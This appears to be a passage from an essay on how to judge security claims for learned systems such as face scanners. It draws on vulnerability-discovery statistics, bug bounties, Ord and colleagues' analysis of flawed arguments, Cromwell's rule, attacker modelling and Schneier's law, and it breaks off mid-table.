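If a product's stock of flaws is running out, people who keep searching equally hard should find fewer over time. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for such a decline in the May 2003 edition of a public database of software vulnerabilities. He examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, with 111 vulnerabilities, and Solaris 2.5.1, with 106. None showed a reliable downward trend. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they first appeared in a released product. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

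Rescorla also pooled 1,391 vulnerabilities in a way that he knew would exaggerate any decline in the rate of discovery. Even then, the estimated half-life was about 2.5 years, the time searchers would take to find half of the remaining flaws. The most severe flaws disappeared no faster than the rest. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, and questioned whether publishing newly found flaws did any good. Publication tells attackers about a flaw they might never have found, and many users are slow to install the patch.

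His data could not rule out a substantial decline either. For vulnerabilities that first appeared in 1998, the number found per quarter fell by an estimated 0.32 each quarter, but the margin of error was about 0.44.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), used better data on a single system, OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long given priority to security. They traced each vulnerability to the version that introduced it. Of the flaws already present in May 1998, people reported 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second. The 95 percent ranges, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

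The decline was slow. Half of the reported flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years after the 1998 release. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models of the discoveries and found one that fitted acceptably. Under that model, searchers had found an estimated 67.6 percent of the original flaws by the end, leaving about 42 unfound. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline, but a note added later refers readers to the slower estimate.

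Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were searching. If half of the people studying OpenBSD had stopped, reports could have fallen from 58 to 28 without any drop in the number of remaining flaws. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people contributing security fixes to Mozilla and Tomcat changed in proportion to the number of fixes, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. That might mean that more people find more flaws, or that a rush of newly found flaws brings in more people to fix them.

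More recent evidence suggests that searching can deplete the flaws in a stable program, over years rather than months. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. They found that both became less vulnerable with time, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

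A learned system may benefit less from years of searching for flaws. At the end of the 2006 study, at least 61 percent of OpenBSD's lines were unchanged since 1998, so most of what people had learned about the old code still applied. Retraining a model can change its parameters throughout. The new version may have lost some old weaknesses and gained others, so the years spent searching its predecessor may be weaker evidence of its security.

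### Why each discovery costs more than the last

Paddy's bugs were all equally hard to find, but real flaws vary enormously, and Böhme notes that most kinds of program behaviour are rare. Testers find the easy ones first. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, describes what theory predicts when a large system has many flaws of widely varying difficulty. After t hours of testing and repair, the rate at which the system fails is roughly

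K/t

where K is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code. After a million hours, testers have found most of the flaws that take less than a million hours each, so the next one takes about that long.

If K is 1, a product that has been tested for 1,000 hours will run for about 1,000 more before the next failure. At 100 dollars an hour, finding that failure costs 100,000 dollars. After 10,000 hours of testing, the next failure takes about 10,000 more hours to find and costs a million dollars. Anderson expects companies to eventually stop paying testers and release a trial version to the public, whose testing is much cheaper.

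The increasing time needed to find each flaw helps defenders, because an attacker who starts after these repairs faces the same long wait for the next one. It also means that defenders will probably never finish, since the formula predicts that the failure rate halves each time total testing doubles but never reaches zero.

Long survival can be a sign that a flaw will last. Lohn (2018), in *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, studied how often programmers revise old code, assuming that they will notice or remove a well-hidden flaw only if they change the line that contains it. For Firefox's C++ code, his fitted curve implies that 22 percent of lines will never change. Programmers change about 3.7 percent of the other still-unchanged lines in each new version.

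In Lohn's model, a hidden flaw starts with a 22 percent chance of being in a line that nobody will ever revise. If the flaw is still there after 40 versions, that chance has risen to about 56 percent, and the chance that the next version removes it has fallen from 2.8 to 1.6 percent. The model leaves out testing and actual attacks, which can also expose a flaw.

### Years without a known break

Banks use cryptographic processors to protect the PINs of cash machine customers. When Anderson wrote about them, these devices had been around for some 20 years, but for most of that time few people outside the payment industry had taken any interest in them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. No attacks had been published earlier mainly because hardly anyone was looking for them.

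Hours of search are a better measure of how hard an attack is to find than years on the market, because a system can be on the market for twenty years without anyone looking for attacks. If searchers of a certain skill would find working attacks at a constant hourly rate, they can apply the rule of three. After H hours without a success, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that finding an attack takes people of their skill at least H/3 hours on average. For example, if five experts each spend a 40-hour week trying to attack a face scanner and fail, they can claim an average of at least 67 hours.

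Outsiders rarely know H, and the number of users is a poor substitute for it. Anderson observed that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If every user had contributed equally to testing, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable, which it clearly was not.

Motives affect how many flaws people find in a given number of hours. Anderson thought that evaluators paid by the vendor were often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. In the early 1990s, for example, Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, and students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they put considerable energy into breaking the encryption.

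People may also find an attack and not report it publicly. In his 2001 paper, Anderson described the choice an American intelligence agency would face if it found a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. If only one finder in four reports an attack, 10,000 hours of searching without a public report support a lower limit of about 830 hours per discovery, instead of 3,300.

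For the same reason, a short list of known flaws is weak evidence of security. OpenSSL is software that encrypts internet connections. After its serious Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, its developers made three times as many code changes per month, and by the end of 2016 people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The code also became much less complex during this time. Someone who judged the software by its number of known vulnerabilities would have concluded that it was getting worse.

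### When searching suddenly becomes cheaper

All these estimates assume that future searchers will work much as past ones did. New tools, such as AI models that read code or write attacks, can make that assumption false. Nasr and colleagues already used such models for much of their search.

If a product has had 10,000 hours of testing, Anderson's formula predicts that the next flaw will take about another 10,000 hours to find. Suppose a new tool makes every flaw ten times easier to find. An attacker with the tool then needs only about 1,000 hours. If the defenders use the same tool for 9,000 hours and repair what they find, the attacker's expected wait returns to 10,000 hours.

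In the long run, a tool that helps attackers and defenders equally doesn't change the balance between them. Anderson proved a version of this result when asking whether publishing source code helps attackers more than defenders, but he assumed ideal conditions, including that developers fix each flaw as soon as someone finds it. In the short run, whoever uses the tool first has the advantage. A machine may do 9,000 hours of search in a weekend, but the developers still have to check the reports, write the repairs and get users to install them.

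The number of reports a tool produces is therefore a poor measure of what it has achieved. Suppose it reports 1,000 flaws, the maintainers spend an hour on each report, and 50 turn out to be real. The maintainers have spent 20 hours of skilled work for each real flaw, however little effort the search took. Anderson foresaw something similar for Brian, who would send so many bug reports that Microsoft would stop reading them.

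The age of the confirmed flaws is more informative. A tool that mainly finds mistakes programmers made last month may only be catching them sooner than ordinary testing would. But if it finds a serious flaw that experts missed for 20 years, their review gave less protection against this kind of search than people had assumed, and similar products deserve less trust until someone has searched them with the same tool.

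### What a bounty can reveal

Companies offer rewards, called bug bounties, to people who report flaws in their products. Such prices might show how hard a flaw is to find, even when nobody knows how many hours people have spent looking. Schechter proposed a market in undiscovered vulnerabilities, reasoning that the price would approximate the cost of the labour needed to find one. If flaws in one browser sold for 10,000 dollars and similar flaws in another for 100,000, the second browser would probably be harder to attack. Ozment and Schechter later thought such prices might be more useful than counts of reported flaws, but complained that the firms already buying vulnerabilities kept their prices secret.

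Anderson reports in *Security Engineering* that an exploit for a platform such as the iPhone can sell for a million dollars or more if it uses a flaw the maker doesn't know about. Firms such as Zerodium buy exploits and sell them to governments. These high prices suggest that working attacks on such phones are scarce, but they also show that the attacks exist, which is evidence against the claim that nobody can break in.

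A price also reflects what the attack is worth to the buyer. An iPhone exploit is valuable partly because many important people carry iPhones, and an equally difficult attack on an obscure door lock might sell for very little. A government that buys an exploit for a million dollars may be able to use it on many phones, which would lower the cost per victim.

An unclaimed reward is even harder to interpret. Suppose an expert could spend three months studying a product, at a cost of 50,000 dollars, with a 10 percent chance of finding an attack. The search is worthwhile only if the reward is above 500,000 dollars, so an offer of 100,000 dollars could go unclaimed for years, even though a lucky searcher would need only three months. Someone who did find an attack might also sell it to another buyer for more.

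Prize contests have the opposite problem, because the organisers do not pay for most of the work. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues held, the prizes came to 500 dollars for each challenge that competitors beat. That is how little a sponsor could pay for the attacks, but it leaves out the competitors' unpaid hours. Many of them may have taken part for fun or reputation.

High prices for flaws can also lead people to create new ones. In 2012, Anderson and his colleagues came across a volunteer who had deliberately contributed vulnerable code to an open-source project. Anderson believed the volunteer hoped for a six-figure payment if the code ended up in widely used products.

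## The chance that the security argument itself is wrong

Suppose the maker of a face scanner concludes from its test results, proofs and past searches for attacks that the chance of a break-in over the next year is one in a million. The argument behind this figure may contain a mistake. If arguments of this kind are wrong more often than once in a million times, the chance of a mistake matters more than the figure.

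### A formula for flawed arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the problem for rare catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts and accidents in physics experiments. They write X for the event and A for the statement that the argument about it is sound. A report can give only P(X|A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. Its readers want P(X), and the rules of probability connect the two:

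P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

For the scanner, P(X|A) is 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10 percent chance of a break-in if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005

That is about 0.5 percent, or 5,000 times the maker's figure. If the engineers improve their first figure to 1 in a billion, the total falls from 0.500095 percent to 0.5000001 percent. Even a proof that a break-in is impossible would leave the total at 0.5 percent, since the proof only makes P(X|A) zero. To halve the total, the maker would have to halve either the chance of a flaw or the chance that a flaw leads to a break-in.

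Doubt about the argument raises the estimate here only because the maker's figure was so low, and it lowers very high estimates in the same way. Suppose a critic argues that a break-in is 99.9999 percent certain. With the same 5 percent chance that the argument is wrong, and the same 10 percent chance of a break-in if it is, the total falls to about 95.5 percent.

The 0.5 percent figure also doesn't show how the break-ins would be distributed. If a million people use the scanner, it implies about 5,000 break-ins on average. But everyone's security depends on the same argument, so about one person would suffer a break-in if the argument is sound, and about 100,000 would if it is flawed.

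### How arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide A, the claim that the argument is sound, into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model built from it fits the case, and the calculations are correct. If these have probabilities of 99, 97 and 99 percent, the whole argument has a 95 percent chance of being sound. An argument can therefore have a 5 percent chance of a flaw even when no single part is likely to be wrong. In security, the theory can include an unproved assumption about which problems computers cannot solve. The model used in the seL4 proof left out the timing effects behind Spectre, and Anderson's story of Paddy and Brian contained a tenfold error in the calculation.

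Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower limit, because many flawed papers never get retracted. Another study found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, but these were mostly rounding and copying errors, which need not affect a paper's conclusion. For learned defences, the record of expert attacks is more relevant, and it suggests a P(not A) far above 5 percent.

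One argument Ord and colleagues examine concerns the safety of a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some physicists had worried that the collider might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the chance of this below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated chance of disaster.

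The argument did turn out to have a gap. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies despite natural collisions of the same kind. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even in a universe where most planets are destroyed. They corrected the argument and still found a risk below 1 in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and a critic who treats every flaw in a security argument as proof that an attack exists sets P(X|not A) to 1 without giving a reason.

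According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told a conference that the chance of the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, causing a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of guessing a lock's 128-bit key at the first attempt is similarly small, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. But suppose there is a one in a million chance that a programming mistake makes the lock's key one of only 1,000 strings, and that the attacker knows which strings they are. The chance that the first guess succeeds is then at least one in a billion, more than 10²⁹ times higher. The original calculation is correct only for a lock that works as designed.

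A second argument can reduce the doubt if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. The study's first argument was that any black holes would quickly evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, which would make similar black holes from space noticeable. The third was that even stable, neutral ones would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If a scanner's maker has two independent arguments, each with a 5 percent chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25 percent. If a break-in then has a 10 percent chance, the overall risk is about 0.025 percent, down from 0.5 percent with one argument. If the two arguments share an assumption that has a 2 percent chance of being false, the overall risk is about 0.2 percent.

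### Why zero is different from a very small number

In 1650, Oliver Cromwell wrote to the leaders of the Church of Scotland and begged them to think it possible that they might be mistaken. The statistician Dennis Lindley named a rule after him: nobody should give a factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The reason lies in Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence E should change the probability of a hypothesis H:

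P(H|E) = P(E|H) P(H) / P(E)

If the prior P(H) is zero, Bayes' theorem gives a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. Statistics How To's *Cromwell’s Rule* quotes Lindley's complaint that someone with a zero prior "will never be influenced by any data". In John D. Cook's *musicians drunks and oliver cromwell* (2008), a drunk claims to predict coin tosses and gets ten out of ten right. Guessing gets ten tosses right only once in 1,024 tries, so an observer who gave the claim a one in a million chance should now give it about one in a thousand, while an observer who started at zero will remain at zero.

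Suppose a manager thinks there is a one in a million chance that a printed photo can unlock the company's scanner. Several outsiders then demonstrate the attack independently, and each demonstration is 100 times as likely if the attack works as if it doesn't. The manager should now think the chance is about 50 percent after three demonstrations and about 99 percent after four. A manager who started at zero would have to conclude that all four were tricks or accidents, and would have no reason to pay for a test, since no result could change that manager's estimate.

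A tiny prior probability can be almost as bad as zero, even though it satisfies Cromwell's rule. If the manager gives a working attack a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and allows a one in a million chance that someone has staged all the demonstrations together, a conspiracy starts out 10³⁴ times as likely as a working attack. More demonstrations won't change that ratio, since they are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the manager can't learn from them that the attack works.

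### Are 0 and 1 probabilities at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, went further than Lindley in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. He argues that 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities, much as infinity does not count as an integer. His argument uses odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false:

odds = P/(1 − P)

In odds form, Bayes' rule says that the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a given piece of evidence moves a belief the same distance wherever it starts. On a decibel scale, a probability of 0.9999 is at 40 and 0.99999 is at 50, and evidence with a ratio of ten covers the gap. A probability of 1 is at infinity, so no finite amount of such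 evidence can make someone certain who started out less than certain, as Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* also concludes.

This argument is right about learning, but it doesn't show that probabilities of 0 and 1 are illegitimate. The infinity comes from the choice of scale. The logarithm of an empty bank balance is also minus infinity, yet the balance can be zero. The argument also assumes that every likelihood ratio is finite. If some evidence were impossible under the rival hypothesis, observing it once would make us certain. To rule this out, we have to assume that no observation is impossible, which is close to what the argument was supposed to establish.

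Ordinary probability theory also needs the number 1, because a claim is either true or false and the probabilities of those two outcomes must add up to 1. The formula for flawed arguments relies on this when it divides the possibilities into A and not A. Yudkowsky concedes that mathematicians would have to rederive such results, but replies that a real die might land on its edge, so even "some number from 1 to 6" is uncertain. He is right about the die, but "it shows a number from 1 to 6, or it doesn't" is still certain by logic.

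A probability of zero under one way of choosing inputs doesn't mean that no attack exists. If a computer could draw a perfectly random number between 0 and 1, the chance of drawing exactly 0.5 would be zero, although 0.5 is a possible result. Similarly, an idealised scanner's acceptance region could have zero volume and still contain a working attack. Random sampling would have zero probability of finding that input, but an attacker who knew it could use it.

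Cromwell's rule still holds for factual claims. It is certain that a filter which refuses every prompt lets no harmful prompt through. But the claim that a particular product always refuses is a factual one about software and machines, so its probability should stay below 1.

### Attacks that nobody has thought of

Yudkowsky considers adding a "magical symbol" for "all possibilities I haven't considered", though he would rather do without one. Security analysts can hardly avoid using a similar placeholder, because their list of possible attacks doesn't include types they haven't thought of.

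The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces this problem to John Stuart Mill, who thought that besides the theories people consider there are probably a thousand others that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". The physicist Pierre Duhem gave the example of light. An experiment might show that light is not a stream of particles, but this proves that it is a wave only if it cannot be anything else. The philosopher Kyle Stanford later argued from history that scientists are unlikely to think of all the plausible alternatives to the theories they accept, as Ruhmkorff (2011) summarises in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*.

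The encyclopedia also offers an analogy with curves: infinitely many pass through any finite set of points, so adding points never narrows them to one. It notes that scientists seldom do anything as simple as fitting curves. The analogy is closer for learned systems, because a test reveals the input-output map at only a finite number of points, and a vast number of maps agree with all of them. Some of these maps are more plausible than others, so a scanner that has rejected 10,000 varied photographs will probably reject the next ordinary one too.

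A team can reserve some probability for attacks it hasn't listed, and base the amount on how often past attacks came as a surprise. Suppose it estimates a 3.5 percent chance that somebody breaks in by a method on its list. It then finds that six of 20 successful attacks on similar products used methods missing from the lists analysts had made beforehand. If that 30 percent still applies, the listed methods account for only 70 percent of the risk. The total is therefore 3.5/0.7, or 5 percent, of which 1.5 percentage points come from attacks nobody on the team has imagined.

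Suppose the team repairs the product until the listed methods contribute only 0.35 percent. If the repairs don't also stop unlisted attacks, the total falls to 1.85 percent, and about four fifths of it comes from "anything else". Bayes' rule is little help in reducing that part, because nobody can say how likely a given test result would be if an unimagined attack existed.

If time passes and no attack is found, that is some evidence that none exists. Ruhmkorff reports that critics of Stanford object that individual scientists may miss an alternative that the whole community would find. He rejects two replies made on Stanford's behalf and still doubts that Stanford has shown such alternatives to be likely today. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the likelihood of an undiscovered rival depends on how the research community is organised and how long the theory has been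 around. The same reasoning applies to attacks. Suppose there is an even chance that a new type of attack on a scanner exists. If researchers would have had a 90 percent chance of finding it by now, their failure lowers the probability that it exists to 9 percent. If they would have had only a 10 percent chance, the probability is still 47 percent.

### How often very confident people are right

Experiments can also show how far to trust extreme confidence. In 1977, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and had them state the odds that their answers were correct. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right about 73 percent of the time. At odds from 10,000 to 1 up to a million to 1, they were right about 85 to 90 percent of the time, although even odds of 10,000 to 1 imply only about one wrong answer in 10,000.

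The participants were answering trivia questions from memory, and engineers who have checked a calculation should do better. There is also evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence, and all of them regularly find out whether they were right.

Nobody gets that kind of feedback on one-in-a-million claims. Suppose an engineer makes 1,000 of them over a career, and the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the claimed rate. The engineer would have about a 90 percent chance of never seeing a failure. A career without a failure is therefore almost no evidence that the claims were accurate.

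Some tiny probabilities are still reliable. Ord and colleagues repeat Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery without correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. A lottery's organisers know how the draw works and can check their calculation against millions of tickets. The maker of a learned system usually has neither advantage when it claims that nobody will find an attack.

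### Guessing at the chance of a flaw

The 5 percent and the 10 percent in the scanner example were guesses, and some people would object to using them at all, on the view that one-off events which are hard to model have no probability. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues against that view. A buyer who uses the maker's figure unchanged is also guessing, because doing so assumes that the chance of a flaw is practically zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, replies that risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgements.

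A range shows the uncertainty better than a single guess. If the chance of a flaw is between 1 and 20 percent, and the chance of a break-in given a flaw is between 1 and 50 percent, the chance of both is between 0.01 and 10 percent. That range is too wide to set an insurance premium, but even its lower end is about 100 times the maker's figure of one in a million.

Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. In their example, a report puts a risk at 1 in a billion, and their method raises that estimate to 1 in a million. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that the method is wrong and readers should accept the report's figure, the weighted average of the two estimates is still about 1 in 10 million.

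Another worry is that the method could make everything look too dangerous, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Similarly, if a buyer adds an unexplained 0.5 percent to the risk of both a password system and a face scanner, the addition gives no reason to prefer either one. It matters when the buyer has grounds to think that the security argument for one product is weaker, or is choosing between using a system and doing without it.

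Whether a given chance of a break-in is acceptable also depends on how much it would cost. A 0.5 percent chance of losing 200 dollars is an average loss of one dollar, which most phone owners would accept for the convenience. If a break-in would cost 100 million dollars, the same chance is an average loss of 500,000 dollars, and a second, independent lock may be worth buying.

### Attackers who choose

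Unlike asteroids, attackers decide what to do partly based on what they know. A common counterterrorism formula ignores this and multiplies the probability of an attack (threat) by the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and by the damage (consequence). *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) objects that these factors are ambiguous and often correlated, and that multiplying them doesn't show where to spend money on defence. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett et al., 2010) defends expected damage as a useful first indicator and argues that the probabilities depend on what analysts know in fundamentally the same way as those for natural hazards.

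Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with invented examples. In one, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker, who has seen the ranking, always picks the third. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening.

Another example works even if the experts keep their estimates secret. In this example, everybody knows that attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B a 60 percent chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 for one of the two attacks, or to 200,000 for both. The attacker seems likely to choose B, so according to the formula the defender should defend against B alone. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack would work. The table gives the expected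 deaths, calculated from these numbers.

| What the attacker can find out | All defence against B | Defence split between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender doesn't know which row applies, splitting the defence keeps the worst case at 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences this way, which they call robust optimisation. The defender considers a set of possible attack probabilities and picks the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. However, splitting gives a worse result if the attacker turns out to know nothing.

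Past success rates can also mislead. In a third example, the defender sees only the bottom row of the next table and concludes that A is the more dangerous attack.

| Attackers | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as well as A for both groups. A has the higher overall rate only because elite attackers mostly used it. If stronger defences against A push everyone towards B, the success rate within each group roughly doubles. The example assumes that elite attackers chose A a thousand times even though B worked better for them, presumably for another reason, such as cost. Still, a company that logs attacks on its login page usually doesn't know how skilled each attacker was, so it could make the same mistake.

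Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods from toy examples would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the counterexample, but it doesn't show how often the formula misleads in practice. They also cite Philip Tetlock's research as evidence that experts predict the actions of other countries and political leaders slightly worse than random guessing would. That is a reason to be cautious about expert judgement, although predicting political events is different from predicting break-ins to commercial products.

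Their examples show that the defender should model what the attacker might learn before assigning a probability to what the attacker will do. The examples use probabilities throughout, so they are not a reason to give up probability. In the formula for flawed arguments, modeling what the attacker might learn affects P(X|not A) most. For a thief who finds a phone on a train, a flaw in the scanner's security argument may make almost no difference, because the thief will never discover it. For a well-funded group that has bought ten copies of the phone to study, the chance of a break-in given a flaw might be close to 1. With a 5 percent chance of a flaw, the total chance of a break-in could range from about one in a million to about 5 percent, depending on the attacker.

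## How engineers argue about attackers they do not know

Designers seldom know who will attack their product. Engineers deal with this partly by assuming the worst about the attacker and partly by stating exactly which attackers a claim covers. Suppose a salesperson tells a company that there is zero chance of fooling the face-recognition door to its laboratory. No evidence could support that claim, but evidence may support a claim limited to specific kinds of attackers.

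### Designs that their own makers cannot break

Engineers may argue that their own system is secure because they spent a month trying to break it and failed. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier's well-known reply is that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can "create an algorithm that he himself can't break". The writer Cory Doctorow named this Schneier's law in 2004 and applied it to security systems in general. The idea is much older. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier quotes Charles Babbage's 1864 remark that everybody who knows a little about ciphers is convinced he can construct one that nobody else can decipher.

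Schneier objects to people concluding that nobody can break their design because they can't break it themselves. Someone who overlooked a weakness while building a system will probably overlook it again while testing. Almost all of the 13 image-classifier defences from 2020 had withstood attacks by their own developers, and all 13 failed when outsiders attacked them.

Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, imagines an engineer whose first bridge collapses after a day, the second after three days and the third after two weeks. The fourth has stood for a month. A door whose maker has fixed three published weaknesses and has heard of no others for a month is much like the fourth bridge.

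Schneier advises buyers to ask what the designer has broken before. A failed attack on a face scanner is better evidence that it is secure if the attacker has defeated many other scanners than if they have defeated none. But Herley and van Oorschot warn against treating an authority's word as evidence. An expert who examined a scanner for an afternoon may have searched it less thoroughly than five unknown testers did in a month.

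### Satan's computer

Engineers who want a reliable program have to plan for random errors. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, calls this programming Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), describe the harder task of sending messages over a network that an enemy controls. Such a network behaves like a computer that gives "subtly and maliciously wrong" answers at the worst possible moment. Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue for MIRI, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), similarly distinguishes random inputs from inputs chosen to cause trouble.

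Anderson and Needham describe one of Britain's largest banks, which wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, where the machine could check it. A criminal with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's and withdrew that person's money using his own PIN. He didn't need to break the encryption, because nothing linked the encrypted PIN to the account number. Encrypting the two together would have prevented this attack.

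The laboratory door poses a similar design choice. Its camera is outside, its lock is inside, and a cable carries the message "open" from the camera to the lock. A designer who worries about Murphy adds a check for garbled messages, while one who worries about Satan assumes that an attacker can record the message and replay it later. To prevent this, the lock sends the camera a fresh random number, and the camera returns a signed message naming the employee, the door and that number. Anderson and Needham's general rule, the explicitness principle, is that messages should contain whatever names and proof of freshness they depend on, and that designers should state their assumptions and goals.

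Even a designer who tries to assume the worst can leave something out. In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a way for two people, Alice and Bob, to prove their identities over a network. They assumed an intruder who could read, change and replay any message, and called this extreme view "the only safe one". In their method, Alice sends Bob a random number and her name, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob sends back her number and one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice then returns his number.

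Gavin Lowe found an attack 17 years later. Alice starts a session with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie poses as Alice and sends her number and name to Bob. He can't read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice, who thinks it came from Charlie. She decrypts Bob's number and returns it to Charlie, who sends it to Bob. Bob believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob's reply had included his name, Alice would have noticed that it wasn't from Charlie.

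Paulson (2022) reports in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that Needham was "jolly annoyed". The intruder in the 1978 paper controlled the network but was not one of its users, so Alice would never have started a session with him. Needham had a fair point about what the paper claimed, but that would not have helped anyone who used the method on a network with dishonest users. Because the paper described its attacker, readers could at least see which assumption had failed.

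### Removing an assumption

Security professionals tend to notice how things could go wrong. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls learning that the maker of a toy ant farm posts live ants to its customers. He was struck that it would send them to anyone whose address he gave. Yudkowsky's dialogue divides this mindset into two skills. One, which he calls "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking them. The other is looking for assumptions that the system's safety depends on and redesigning the system so that it no longer needs them.

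His main example is a file of passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Even if the programmer encrypts that key too, and continues until there are seven keys in seven places, the computer can still recover every password, and an attacker might trick it into doing so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a value that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever a user types and compares the result with the stored hash, so a thief who reads the file can't log in by typing the hashes.

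The hash does not make the system invulnerable, because somebody may reverse it or a user may choose "password" as a password. Yudkowsky therefore still recommends protecting the password file as a second line of defence.

An ordinarily paranoid designer of a face recognition lock for a laboratory door adds a detector for photographs, then one for silicone masks, then one for nylon masks. The lock still relies on the assumption that nobody can present a convincing copy of an employee's face. A hash cannot remove this assumption, because no two pictures of a face are identical and even slightly different pictures have different hashes. The designer could instead require a card containing a secret key as well as a matching face, so that even a perfect mask would not open the door by itself. The lock would then depend on employees keeping their cards safe, which is easier than hiding their faces.

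MIRI's dialogue suggests writing down the reasons for believing a system is safe as plain facts, without words such as "works" or "succeeds". For the door, "the cable is secure" would become "an outsider cannot produce a message that the lock accepts", which an engineer can check. The dialogue's claim that few people can learn this way of thinking is less convincing, since it offers no data.

### Why precautions accumulate

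Worst-case reasoning can always justify another precaution. The door's maker might recommend a depth camera, then a heat sensor, then a guard. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues that no observation could show that such a measure is unnecessary.

We can call a door secure if nobody will ever break in through it. A break-in proves that a door is insecure, but ten years without one don't prove that it is secure, because someone may break in during the eleventh. So we can never observe that a door is secure. This means we can't refute the claim that every door without a depth camera is insecure, because we would need to identify a secure door without one. The table shows how this differs from other claims.

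| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
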